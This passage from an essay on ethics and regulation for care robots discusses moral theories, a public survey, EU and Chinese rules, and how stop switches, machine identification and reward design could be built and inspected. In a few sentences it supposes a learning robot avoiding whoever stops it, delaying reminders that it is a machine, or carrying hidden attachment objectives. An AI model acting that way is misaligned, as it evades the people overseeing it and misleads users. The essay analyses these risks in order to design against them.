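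Formosa and Ryan reply that a robot without ethical reasoning still acts on its programmers' decision about the wine. They are right, so the difficulty of the question does not favour either approach. But people who all support research on ethical robots disagree so much about a glass of wine that van Wynsberghe and Robbins have reason to doubt that manufacturers know what a good robot would do. Neely's answer is the most useful to a designer, because a buyer can know the robot's purpose before it arrives.

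Ethical software can also be misused, as Winfield's "dark side" experiment showed, and none of the replies answers this problem.

### Better morals and better theories

Some machine ethicists expect robots to become better at morality than people, because robots do not get tired or favour their relatives. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that this assumes a known standard of moral truth. They add that good moral judgement may require emotion, and that people may lose the skill of making moral decisions if they hand those decisions to machines.

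Formosa and Ryan answer the first objection with the example of a car crash. A human driver reacts by instinct, whereas a car may have time to take moral considerations into account. To prefer the car's decision, one need only believe that it is better to consider a life-and-death choice than not to. This is a fair answer for split-second decisions, but a decision about an overdue tablet can often wait an hour or more, which gives a nurse time to consider it too.

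Winfield denies that any existing robot reasons better than people do, and GenEth's results showed that it agreed with ethicists, not that it reasoned better than they did. The Andersons nevertheless hope that well-behaved robots could serve as role models. *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents* invites people with such hopes to explain how robots would improve human morality.

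Poulsen likens the worry about losing skill to Socrates' fear that writing would weaken people's memories. Formosa and Ryan take the worry more seriously but think it depends on how much people delegate. For example, a daughter may never learn how to talk to her father about his illness if his robot steps in whenever he refuses a tablet.

The last reason is that building ethical robots improves our understanding of morality. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that ethical theories have little to do with how people reason. Formosa and Ryan point out that the Andersons claim to have extracted a previously unstated principle of medical ethics from experts' judgements. Winfield values the robots as working models of simple ethical behaviour.

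The moratorium covers only sales and leaves academics free to continue their research, so these replies, though reasonable, are not arguments against it. Winfield called the moratorium premature because companies had not begun to develop such robots for sale. That objection is harder to make now that developers give robots' planners written rules about harm.

### Robots as tools

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson had already made a more general case in 2008, in *Robots Should Be Slaves*. As van Wynsberghe and Robbins summarise it, robots should remain instruments that serve people, and designers should avoid making them moral agents. People will own the robots, so people are responsible for which robots exist and what they can do.

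Formosa and Ryan reply that simple ethical robots can remain tools, because a car that follows a moral rule in a crash has no moral status that would make using it wrong. They take two worries about responsibility more seriously. People tend to treat robots as responsible even when they clearly are not, which can divert blame from developers and owners. And if a robot makes some decisions itself, perhaps nobody is fully responsible for them. Formosa and Ryan think regulation can fill this gap, since the law could hold a robot's maker or owner liable just as it holds owners liable for dogs they cannot fully control. They concede that collective insurance would not satisfy some victims, who want to see a particular person punished.

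The Andersons largely agree with Bryson about blame. They want it to fall on the people who design and build the machine, and they consider it an advantage that their robots are not full ethical agents. Bryson's argument therefore allows a robot to rank duties, provided that everyone treats the ranking as part of the product. It does not allow a manufacturer to escape blame by pointing to the robot's decision. If a care robot does not report a missed heart tablet and the user falls ill, the manufacturer cannot defend itself by saying that the robot chose to respect the user's autonomy, because somebody set the threshold at which the robot would call for help.

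### What designers can settle in advance

A designer can avoid many of these problems by giving the robot less to do. Suppose the care robot only announces that a dose is due, brings the tablet and records the user's answer, and a nurse reads the record each morning. The robot never has to weigh health against privacy, because the designer has already done so. The user can also learn how this works before she accepts the robot. The arrangement fails if a missed dose cannot wait until morning. The robot may also encounter a situation outside its tasks, such as the user lying on the floor.

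Limits on force and speed reduce injuries whatever the robot is trying to do. At half the speed, a robot has a quarter of the kinetic energy, so a collision is much less likely to hurt anyone. But the limits don't help with the overdue tablet, and they make the robot slower to reach a person who is choking.

Human override helps with mistakes the designer did not foresee. Tamir cites a review of studies, most of them small, in which nursing staff worried about whether they would have ultimate control over care robots. However, a stop button can only stop something the robot is doing. If the care robot fails to report a missed dose, nobody knows there is anything to override.

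A robot can also take control from its user. Poulsen and colleagues describe a self-driving wheelchair whose user can take over the steering and speed. If she is about to hit something or someone, the chair locks her out of the controls and drives itself. Overriding her is easy to defend in this case because a sensor can detect the obstacle and other people may be at risk. Neither is true when a user refuses to take a tablet, so a robot that overruled her for her own safety would need a much stronger justification.

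Poulsen uses the wheelchair to argue for a compromise he calls Values in Motion Design. The designer fixes safety and basic care values in advance, and the robot adapts to each user's own priorities within those limits. For example, one user of the care robot might want a reminder every ten minutes, while another might want only one reminder. This leaves the robot some moral freedom, but its decisions are small and the user can correct them. Poulsen reports that a study with 102 participants found such a robot acceptable and usable.

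### Value-sensitive design for care

Van Wynsberghe had developed an alternative to moral reasoning in robots before she and Robbins wrote their critique. It builds on value-sensitive design, in which designers identify which values a product will affect, and whose, and account for them throughout the design process. She adapted the method to care robots by starting with a particular care practice, such as lifting a patient. The designer asks how the robot would change the attention, responsibility and skill involved in the practice, and how the patient can respond.

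In the case of the overdue medicine, this method shows that the earlier calculations missed part of the nurse's work. A nurse who brings a tablet may also notice that the patient's hand is shaking or that she has not eaten. If a robot delivers the tablet, somebody still has to check for such things. The designer might therefore let the robot handle routine reminders and leave every repeated refusal to the nurse, who can ask about the reason. This is better than another reminder, and the robot doesn't need a theory of autonomy to do it.

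The method depends on whom the designer consults, and it gives no automatic answer when a patient and a nurse want different things. It works best when the practice is stable. If the nurse is unreachable and the user asks the robot to tell nobody, the robot still has to act, so the designer needs either a default for that case or a robot that can reason about it. As the designer adds more defaults and ranks them, they start to resemble the explicit rules the designer wanted to avoid.

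### Honest appearance and limits on attachment

Makers give care robots human features partly so that patients will trust the robots and follow their treatment. Tamir calls this deception, because patients may believe that the robot understands them, returns their affection, or is even a person. Tamir proposes limiting deception to the minimum that care requires, being transparent, and respecting patients' autonomy. But openly presenting the robot as a machine could weaken the trust that makes patients cooperate.

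Defenders of ethical robots also disagree about whether robots should imitate feelings. The Andersons, writing in Poulsen and colleagues, say it is wrong to fool vulnerable people into thinking a robot has feelings for them. Rosas does not regard imitated feelings as deception if the robot really follows ethical principles. Formosa and Ryan compare the robot to an actor, whose pretence is harmless as long as the audience knows about it. They make an exception for young children, and the same exception should probably cover some people with dementia.

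The care robot can easily be honest about being a machine. It can look like an appliance and say "Your tablet is due" instead of "I'm worried about you". Fewer users may take their tablets as a result, but a refusal is better evidence of what a user wants if she knows she is refusing a machine and isn't afraid of hurting its feelings.

Formosa and Ryan mention a related concern that robot company could become an excuse for neglecting isolated older people. To limit attachment, a designer can leave out the drive for company and have the robot offer to ring a friend before it suggests another game. These measures stop the robot from seeking attachment for its own sake, but they do not settle what it should do when a lonely user asks it to stay all evening, every evening. A fixed time limit might protect her from dependence, but it would override her clear wish. Tamir notes an argument that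 some patients may prefer a neutral robot to a human carer for certain kinds of care because it better preserves their dignity.

### Who sets the defaults

Somebody has to choose a robot's initial settings, whether it reasons or follows fixed rules. Formosa and Ryan ask whether users, manufacturers or regulators should do so, and treat this as a question about how to build ethical robots, not whether to. But it also bears on whether to build them. If a manufacturer sets the balance between health and privacy for every customer and few change it, one company's view becomes the practice in thousands of homes.

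Each group that could set a robot's ethical rules has a weakness. Manufacturers know the machine but have a commercial interest in how people use it. Doctors can judge what a missed dose would do, but not how much a patient values being left alone. Relatives often pay for the robot and may want more reports than the user does. Users have the strongest claim to decide about their own bodies and information, but some become confused and others will never look at the settings.

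A sensible division would give each party the decisions it knows most about. The manufacturer could fix limits that nobody in the home can remove, such as the robot's maximum force. A doctor could specify which doses are dangerous to miss. While well, the user could decide who hears about a refusal and how often the robot may ask again. Neely's point about consent supports this, since somebody who accepts a health robot agrees in advance to some interference. She also recognises that patients may refuse or withdraw from treatment, so the agreement should not bind the user forever.

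The first default is whether a person receives care from a robot at all. *The Increasing Centrality of Robotic Technology in the Context of Nursing Care* (Gibelli, Ricci and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2014 survey in 27 European countries in which more than half of respondents strongly opposed receiving care from robots. Nearly 90 percent were uncomfortable with robots looking after children or older people. Attitudes may have changed, but a care home that replaces a nurse's visit with a robot has made an ethical decision for its residents before anyone adjusts the robot's settings.

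### How 524 people judged a refused medicine

An online experiment in early 2021 gives some evidence of which default the public would accept. The 524 participants, mostly Brazilian and Portuguese, each read one of eight versions of a story set in 2035. Lena, who is either a nurse or a nursing robot, looks after a woman with a physical illness and no cognitive problems. The woman refuses a medicine because it is unpleasant. Lena explains either the benefits of taking it or the harm of not taking it, then either respects the decision or says that the patient will have to take the medicine.

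Participants rated Lena's behaviour on scales from 1 to 7. Moral acceptance averaged 5.16 when Lena respected the refusal and 4.54 when she did not. Whether Lena was human or a robot made no significant difference to acceptance. When Lena was a robot, the averages were 5.07 and 4.54.

This supports having robots accept a competent adult's refusal after one explanation by default, which a designer can build in without the robot doing any moral reasoning. The support is fairly weak, because even the less popular choice scored above the midpoint of the scale. The acceptance score also combined 16 items, including whether Lena was nice, so it partly measures whether people liked her.

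Participants found Lena warmer when she respected the refusal, but slightly less competent and less trustworthy. She also seemed more trustworthy when she insisted on the medicine and stressed its benefits. If respecting a refusal is the ethical choice, these findings count against the expectation that ethical behaviour wins trust. They also give manufacturers that want their robots to seem trustworthy a reason to make them insistent.

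The story left out the care robot's hardest choice, whether to tell somebody else, and how dangerous it would be to miss the medicine. Lena also never used force. In earlier experiments with a similar story, people judged a robot that medicated a patient by force less acceptable than a human who did the same. The participants who judged Lena volunteered through social networks and acquaintances, and only 11.5 percent said they had ever needed care themselves. People who depend on a carer every day might judge Lena differently.

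The nurse and the robot differed most clearly in how much moral responsibility participants assigned them. The human Lena averaged 4.44 and the robot 3.30, whichever decision she made. The questions covered only Lena, so the answers do not show whether people would instead hold the manufacturer, the doctor or nobody responsible.

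## Laws, standards and guidelines since the mid-2000s

Governments have mostly agreed with Bryson that people and companies should be held responsible for what their robots do. The earliest documents contained advice for designers. Later ones set requirements for the finished product, and in November 2026 China's science ministry also addressed the objectives of a robot's software. None of these texts requires a robot to reason explicitly about ethics.

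### Advice for designers, 2006 to 2017

In 2006 the European Robotics Research Network (EURON), an EU-funded group of laboratories, produced a roadmap for roboethics. Veruggio, who had introduced the term, led the work. The roadmap surveyed ethical problems that robots might cause over the next ten years and was addressed to the people who design, make and use robots. It did not cover ethics built into the robots themselves.

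South Korea's commerce ministry announced in March 2007 that it planned to publish a Robot Ethics Charter later that year. The drafters, who included a science-fiction writer, meant it to cover people who abuse robots as well as robots that harm people. The plan set no specific design requirements for manufacturers. A 2008 law on intelligent robots provided for such a charter.

In the UK, two research councils invited a group that included Bryson and Winfield to a workshop in September 2010. The group replaced Asimov's laws with five principles for people to follow. Robots are tools, and nobody should design them mainly to kill or harm, except for national security. Humans are the responsible agents and should design and operate robots to comply with existing law, including privacy law. Robots are products and should be safe and secure. Robots should not deceive vulnerable users, who should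 be able to tell that a robot is a machine. Finally, it should be clear who is legally responsible for each robot.

The European Parliament's resolution of February 2017 on civil law rules for robotics also treated Asimov's laws as directed at designers, producers and operators, because nobody can convert the laws into machine code. It became famous for asking the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, but the Commission did not take up the idea. The code for engineers in its annex was more practical, calling for an obvious way to switch a robot off and for robots that people can recognise as robots.

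A manufacturer could ignore all four texts without penalty. But most of the later rules, including binding ones, also call for an off switch and for robots to be recognisable as machines.

### Standards that makers can choose to follow

Standards are more detailed than principles, and engineers can test a robot against some of them. Four matter most here, and all are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding:

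| Standard | Edition | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| BS 8611 | 2016, revised 2023 | How to assess and reduce ethical risks |
| ISO 13482 | 2014, with a revision that widens its scope to service robots | Physical safety of personal care robots |
| IEEE 7001 | 2021 | Levels of transparency for different groups of people |
| IEEE 7007 | 2021 | Formal definitions for ethically driven robots |

BS 8611 extends ordinary risk assessment to ethical harm. A designer looks for hazards such as deception, loss of privacy and over-reliance, judges how serious each one is, and changes the robot's design or use to reduce the risk. The care robot's designer would list repeated reminders as a hazard, but would still have to decide how many are too many.

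IEEE 7001 is easier to test. It defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each of five groups, including users, bystanders and accident investigators. At one of the higher levels for users, a person can ask the robot what it would do in a given situation. Winfield, who chaired the working group, had earlier suggested this for care robots. A buyer or regulator has to specify the level a particular robot must reach, because the standard does not.

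IEEE 7007 comes closest to machine ethics. It is an ontology, a set of formal definitions that lets different programs use terms such as "norm" and "ethical violation" in the same way. A designer could use it to express norms like those in equation 14, but would have to get the norms themselves from somewhere else.

ISO 13482 deals with bodily injury, which humanoids can cause by falling. A walking robot falls over when its motors lose power, possibly onto its user, whereas a wheeled robot usually stands still. An ISO project, 25785-1, covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, including legged ones. It was still a working draft in 2025, and even the finished standard would not be written for homes.

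Voluntary standards can acquire legal force. The EU recognised ISO 13482 under its older machinery law, so a maker that followed the standard could presume that its robot met the legal requirements the standard covers. China has a comparable route. On 6 November 2026 its industry ministry published draft rules that would give every robot a unique product code and that cite a voluntary national standard for the format. ITHome's *工信部就机器人“身份证”暂行办法征求意见，全品类机器人“一机一码”* explains that such a standard becomes binding in practice within the scope of any regulation that cites it. A platform for humanoids had already issued codes to more than 28,000 robots by May. The codes help investigators identify a robot's maker and whoever is responsible for it, but they do not improve the robot's conduct.

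### What EU law requires of a home humanoid

Three EU laws matter most to a company that wants to sell a humanoid for the home:

| Law | When it applies | Main effect on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | In stages from February 2025 to August 2028 | Bans harmful manipulation, requires disclosure, and adds further duties for high-risk AI |
| Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027 | Sets safety requirements that the robot must meet before sale |
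| Product Liability Directive | To products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Makes the manufacturer liable for harm from a defect, including a software defect |

The regulations are binding throughout the EU, and the directive takes effect through each country's own law.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to make sure that people who interact directly with an AI system know that it is one, unless this is obvious. The Swedish business paper Dagens PS notes this exception in *Kina vill stoppa robotar från att spela på våra känslor*. The exception probably covers a robot with a visible metal frame standing in front of its user, but is less likely to cover the same robot when it phones a nurse in a natural voice.

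The EU's AI Act has banned certain kinds of manipulation since February 2025, including the exploitation of weaknesses due to age or disability. The ban applies only if the practice materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It probably would not cover a robot that makes a lonely person somewhat fonder of it.

For high-risk AI, the Act also requires risk management, automatic logs and human oversight, including a way to stop the system safely. Amendments in 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). Whether a home humanoid is high-risk depends on what its AI does and how the product laws treat it.

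Under the Machinery Regulation, software that changes its own behaviour or works with some autonomy must not take the machine outside its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. Where relevant, the robot must respond to people appropriately and tell them what it is going to do and why. Designers must consider both physical contact and the psychological stress of working close to the machine.

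If a safety function uses machine learning and evolves by itself, an independent body must assess the robot before sale. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep the function that stops a robot near people separate from the parts that learn. It is less clear whether a neural network that stopped learning at the factory counts as "self-evolving".

The regulation excludes household appliances that EU electrical or radio laws already cover, which could lead a maker to present a simple home robot as an appliance. The EU earlier recognised ISO 13482 under machinery law, which suggests that a personal care robot counts as machinery.

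The Product Liability Directive applies after a product has caused harm. Suppose an update makes the care robot slower to report missed heart tablets, and a user falls ill. She would have to show that the robot was defective and that the defect caused her illness, but not that the company was careless. A court could order the company to disclose evidence, and would presume a defect if the company refused. Damage includes medically recognised harm to mental health, so a robot that harassed someone into a diagnosable illness could also lead to a claim. The directive does not specify when the robot should call a nurse, but it gives the manufacturer a financial reason to prevent bad choices.

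### China's guidelines on what a robot may optimise

On 30 November 2026, China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued ethical guidelines for research and development on intelligent robots. A subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Ethics Committee drafted them. They are advisory, meant as a reference for research institutions and researchers (谷, 2026, *智能机器人研发迎伦理指引 确保人类拥有必要干预和最终控制能力*).

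The guidelines cover more than humanoids. According to ITHome's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发，明确以人为本等 5 项基本原则*, they apply to any robot that can sense its surroundings, make decisions and carry out tasks flexibly in an unstructured or changing environment, so a wheeled care robot could qualify. A robot's degree of autonomy helps determine its risk level and how closely people should supervise it.

Under China's ethics guidelines for intelligent robots, developers of robots for emotional interaction or long-term companionship should assess whether users may become attached, dependent or unable to leave, and provide ways to end both an interaction and a relationship. According to 温 (2026), in *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发*, they must not optimise for longer use or stronger emotional attachment. This ban directly affects motivational systems because it restricts what the software is designed to increase. Unlike the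 EU's ban on manipulation, it does not depend on significant harm.

A company can also end the relationship between a user and a robot. In December 2024 Embodied, the maker of a children's robot called Moxie, announced that it was closing. The robots depended on its servers, and videos of crying children followed, according to Dagens PS. An exit button doesn't help users when the company shuts down. Researchers have since suggested that robots could prepare children for a farewell or run without the manufacturer's servers.

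Robots that keep learning need their own form of human supervision, with limits on what they may decide and set points at which a person must confirm a decision. Developers should reassess the risks, and repeat the ethics review if necessary, after a major update, a gain in autonomy or a move to a new setting. This rule would be hard to apply to a robot that continuously updates its norms, as Malle and colleagues proposed, because many small updates could add up to a major change without any one of them triggering a review.

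*释放机器人创新潜能 守住人类安全底线* (刘, 2026) reports that Li Tao of Nankai University interprets the "people first" principle as giving human safety priority over technical efficiency. He describes oversight as a practical ability to understand, judge and intervene. By that standard, a stop button on the robot's back does not give a bedridden user oversight.

China's 2021 norms for AI were an earlier advisory text that also called for human control. CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) notes that they specified neither enforcement nor punishments. The new guidelines could have more effect through ethics review. The Ministry of Science and Technology's *关于印发《科技伦理审查办法（试行）》的通知* (2023) already requires a review of research that tests, surveys or observes people, which would include a trial of the care robot with residents. A committee could refuse to approve a trial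 that ignored the guidelines, but this would not stop a company from selling a robot it had already developed.

China's binding rules on AI companion services came into force in July 2026, according to Independent en Español's *China propone una normativa para evitar que la gente se enamore de robots humanoides*. They ban emotional manipulation that encourages dependence or damages users' real relationships, and companies may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors. The rules might apply to a humanoid's conversation software if a company provides it as such a service.

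### A proposal to draft a mandatory standard

On 2 December 2026, two days after the guidelines came out, a separate ministry, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, announced a consultation on a plan for a mandatory national standard on the ethical design of humanoids. Comments were open from 3 to 9 December, according to *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026).

China's proposed mandatory ethical standard for humanoid robots is not yet a rule. N1's *Kina uvodi obavezne etičke standarde za humanoidne robote* (2026) reports that officials asked for opinions on starting the work, not on a final text, despite the headline's claim that China is introducing mandatory standards. The plan allows 18 months for drafting, so even if the ministry approved it immediately, the standard might not be ready until mid-2028. Once the standard was in force, Chinese law would prohibit the manufacture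 and sale of products that fail it.

The planned requirements include:

- a continuous indication, while the robot is on, that it is a robot
- limits on excessive emotional companionship and a ban on inducing emotional dependence
- a single control that turns off the robot's emotional mode
- the user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact
- informed consent to data collection, automatic protection in private settings and encrypted storage of biometric data

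Some of these would be hard to apply in care work. A robot that washes or dresses someone makes intimate contact constantly, and the drafters would have to decide whether one confirmation covers the whole task. They would also need an exception for a person who has fallen and cannot answer. If "automatic protection" means that the camera switches off in the bathroom, the robot may not detect a fall there.

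"Excessive" companionship is harder still to define. A limit of two hours a day would be easy to measure, but it would treat a user who has visitors every afternoon the same as one who sees nobody. A test for dependence would address the concern more directly, but a manufacturer could hardly run one before anyone had lived with the robot.

ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026) reports that public bodies, universities and manufacturers are taking part in the drafting. N1 names UBTECH, Unitree and AgiBot among the main drafters, alongside Peking University and an electronics standards institute. These companies know what their robots can do, but they also have a stake in how strict the limits are. Neither report mentions an organisation of patients or carers. The plan does not adopt any existing international standard, so a manufacturer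 that sells in China and Europe may have to meet two sets of tests.

The ethics standard is one of nine in the package, and the others cover areas such as mechanical safety, electrical safety and chargers. The ministry had published a broader draft plan in August. *国家人形机器人产业标准体系建设指南将公开征求意* (周, 2026) reports a target of at least 100 important standards for humanoids by 2028, including ones on ethics and social impact.

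A mandatory standard for humanoids would leave out many robots that do the same work. A tablet on wheels, for example, can also encourage users to become attached to it, but only the advisory guidelines would cover it unless the drafters define "humanoid" broadly.

### Human override

The science ministry's guidelines expect people to be able to pause, adjust or terminate a robot's operation. Maggie would not meet this requirement when its social motivation was dominant, because its table of actions gave obeying and disobeying an order the same score. A stop command cannot be one more motivation that competes with the others. It has to take effect after action selection, much as Arkin's governor does:

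> u = u_safe if stop = 1
>
> u = u_robot if stop = 0  (20)

Here u is the command that reaches the motors, u_robot is the movement the robot's software proposes, and u_safe is a movement the designer has chosen beforehand. For a wheeled robot, u_safe can be a stop. A humanoid has to stand still or sit down safely, so its balancing software must keep running while the rest of its software loses control of the motors. If one neural network handles both balance and the task, the designer has to add a separate controller for u_safe.

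The stop signal also has to last. Suppose the user stops the care robot on its way to the charger. If the signal ends when she lifts her finger, the robot sets off again because energy is still its largest motivation. "Terminate" should therefore remove the goal and prevent the robot from choosing it again until somebody allows it. "Pause" should keep the goal for later. To "adjust" the robot, a person has to be able to see and change its goal, which is easier with a list of duties than with a neural network that stores no readable goal.

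A robot that learns may start avoiding whoever stops it if each stop reduces its reward. The designer could exclude the stops from the learning data, or calculate rewards so that a stop doesn't affect the total. Global Times reports that under the guidelines, developers should pay particular attention to how learning affects human oversight.

An override that stops the robot's motors need not cancel a call for help. The designer has to decide whether the call continues if the user stops the care robot while it is telling the nurse about a missed heart tablet. Ending the call respects the user's control, but it could let a confused user cut off help she needs. The guidelines' confirmation points would raise a similar problem if the robot had to ask before calling, because the designer would have to decide what it does when nobody replies.

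### Identification as a robot

A permanent label or light is the simplest way to identify a robot. The designer can wire the light to the power supply, so that no plan, drive or language model can turn it off. ABC Color reports that the proposed Chinese standard would require robots to reveal their identity when switched on, but the Xinhua report by 周 and 张 describes a continuous indication. A visitor to a home may arrive hours after the robot started and miss an indication given only at startup.

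Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) reports that the guidelines from China's science ministry forbid robots to hide their non-human nature or to imitate a human identity in a way that could mislead people. A robot that runs on a language model therefore needs a check on its speech. The designer could prohibit claims to be human and check each sentence against that rule before the robot speaks. A list of banned phrases would catch "I am a person" but miss "when I was a girl", so the check would probably need its own language model.

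Each channel of communication needs its own notice, because neither a blind user nor the nurse on the telephone can see the light. The robot should announce itself at the start of a call and answer honestly whenever somebody asks. For a user with dementia, the designer would also have to choose how often to repeat the notice, since the user may forget a single announcement but may find constant ones distressing.

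These notices should not depend on anything the robot learns. If people end conversations sooner after being reminded that they are talking to a machine, a robot with a drive for company could learn to delay the reminder.

### No attachment objective

The ban on attachment objectives would change the reward function, the formula that tells a learning robot which results are good. Suppose a companion robot maximises this score:

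> J = V + λ · t  (21)

V is the value of the help that the robot gives, t is the number of minutes that the user spends with it, and λ is the weight on those minutes. One evening the robot can either ring a friend for the user and leave them to talk, or propose another game. The numbers are illustrative:

| Action | V | t | J with λ = 0.01 | J with λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring a friend | 1.0 | 5 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
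| Propose another game | 0.8 | 30 | 1.10 | 0.80 |

Even a small weight on time (λ) makes the robot propose the game, although calling the friend would help more. The guidelines would require λ to be zero, and the robot would then call the friend. The equivalent change in Maggie's design would be to remove loneliness from the wellbeing formula (equation 2), so that company no longer counted as a reward.

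Removing minutes of use from the reward function may not be enough. Suppose the manufacturer replaces them with the user's rating out of five, at a weight of 0.15. A lonely user gives 3 when the robot hands over to a friend and 5 when it stays to play. The call then scores 1.45 and the game 1.55, so the robot proposes the game again. The ratings indirectly reward longer use, even though nobody made it an objective. The developer would have to check what each measure in the reward function encourages over time.

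The wording also leaves some doubt about whether it covers robots that do not learn. Maggie's hand-filled table makes it seek out people when its drive for company is high, but the robot does not optimise anything in the usual sense, so a narrow reading would allow this. A regulator concerned with the effect on the user should probably treat such a drive like a learned objective, because the user experiences the same behaviour.

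The proposed emotional-mode switch faces a related problem. If a designer switched off only the facial expressions on a robot like Breazeal's, its social drive would still make it seek attention. The switch would also have to disconnect that drive from action selection. In a robot that runs on a language model, affectionate speech may not come from a separate component, so switching it off would mean giving the model new instructions and testing whether it follows them.

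### Why none of this requires explicit ethical reasoning

An implicit ethical agent, in Moor's sense, could meet all three requirements. A stop circuit, a light and a reward function without a term for attachment involve no reasoning about right and wrong. The Machinery Regulation's rule that a robot explain its planned actions comes closest to requiring such reasoning, but a robot could satisfy it by saying "I am going to the charger because my battery is low", which requires no concept of ethics.

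Explicit rules are easier to inspect than a neural network, so they might still help a manufacturer show that it complies. However, nothing requires the manufacturer to build them into its robot.

The laws also do not settle the care robot's main dilemma, which is whether to tell a relative that the user has refused a tablet. EU data protection law gives health information special protection, which is a reason not to tell. Product liability gives the manufacturer a reason to have the robot report whenever silence could lead to serious harm. The user's advance consent would resolve the conflict in many cases, but without it the designer still has to choose.

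### How inspectors could check compliance

Identification and override are fairly easy to check on a finished robot. An inspector can disconnect the network, look for the light, and ask the robot in several ways whether it is human. The inspector can also trigger the stop function while the robot is walking, carrying a hot drink or standing close to somebody, and measure how long the robot takes to reach a safe posture. Engineers could formally verify the small program behind equation 20, proving that no ordinary movement command gets through until a person releases the stop. Physical tests would still be necessary because the proof would not show that the robot keeps its balance.

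An attachment objective is easier to hide because it may exist only in the training process. To find it, an inspector would need the reward function, the training data and the measures the company used to choose between versions of the software. If the team released whichever version kept people talking longest, it optimised the robot for longer use, even if the robot's code contains no such objective.

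Behaviour can be a second source of evidence. Testers could say goodbye to the robot 100 times when it is new and 100 times after it has spent six months with users, and count how often it tries to prolong the visit. A rise from 5 to 20 attempts would justify a closer look at what the robot had learned, though it would not prove that anyone had set an attachment objective.

China's ethics review procedure could give reviewers some of the documents they need. In 2026 the industry ministry and nine other departments issued pilot rules on AI ethics review (Yao, 2026, *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI*). Applicants submit their data sources, algorithmic mechanisms and risk assessments before a project starts, and reviewers decide within 30 days, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. Projects that affect psychological behaviour or use highly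 automated decisions, which could well include companion robots, also go through a government-led expert review.

But a review at that stage covers only a plan, and a robot's patterns of behaviour may develop only after months in a home. Later checks would need records of what it did there. The Machinery Regulation requires some autonomous machines to keep data on safety-related decisions for a year, but only so that authorities can check the machine's conformity. This requirement would probably not cover a log of how the robot responded each time its user tried to end a conversation, so the manufacturer would have to choose to keep one, with the user's consent.
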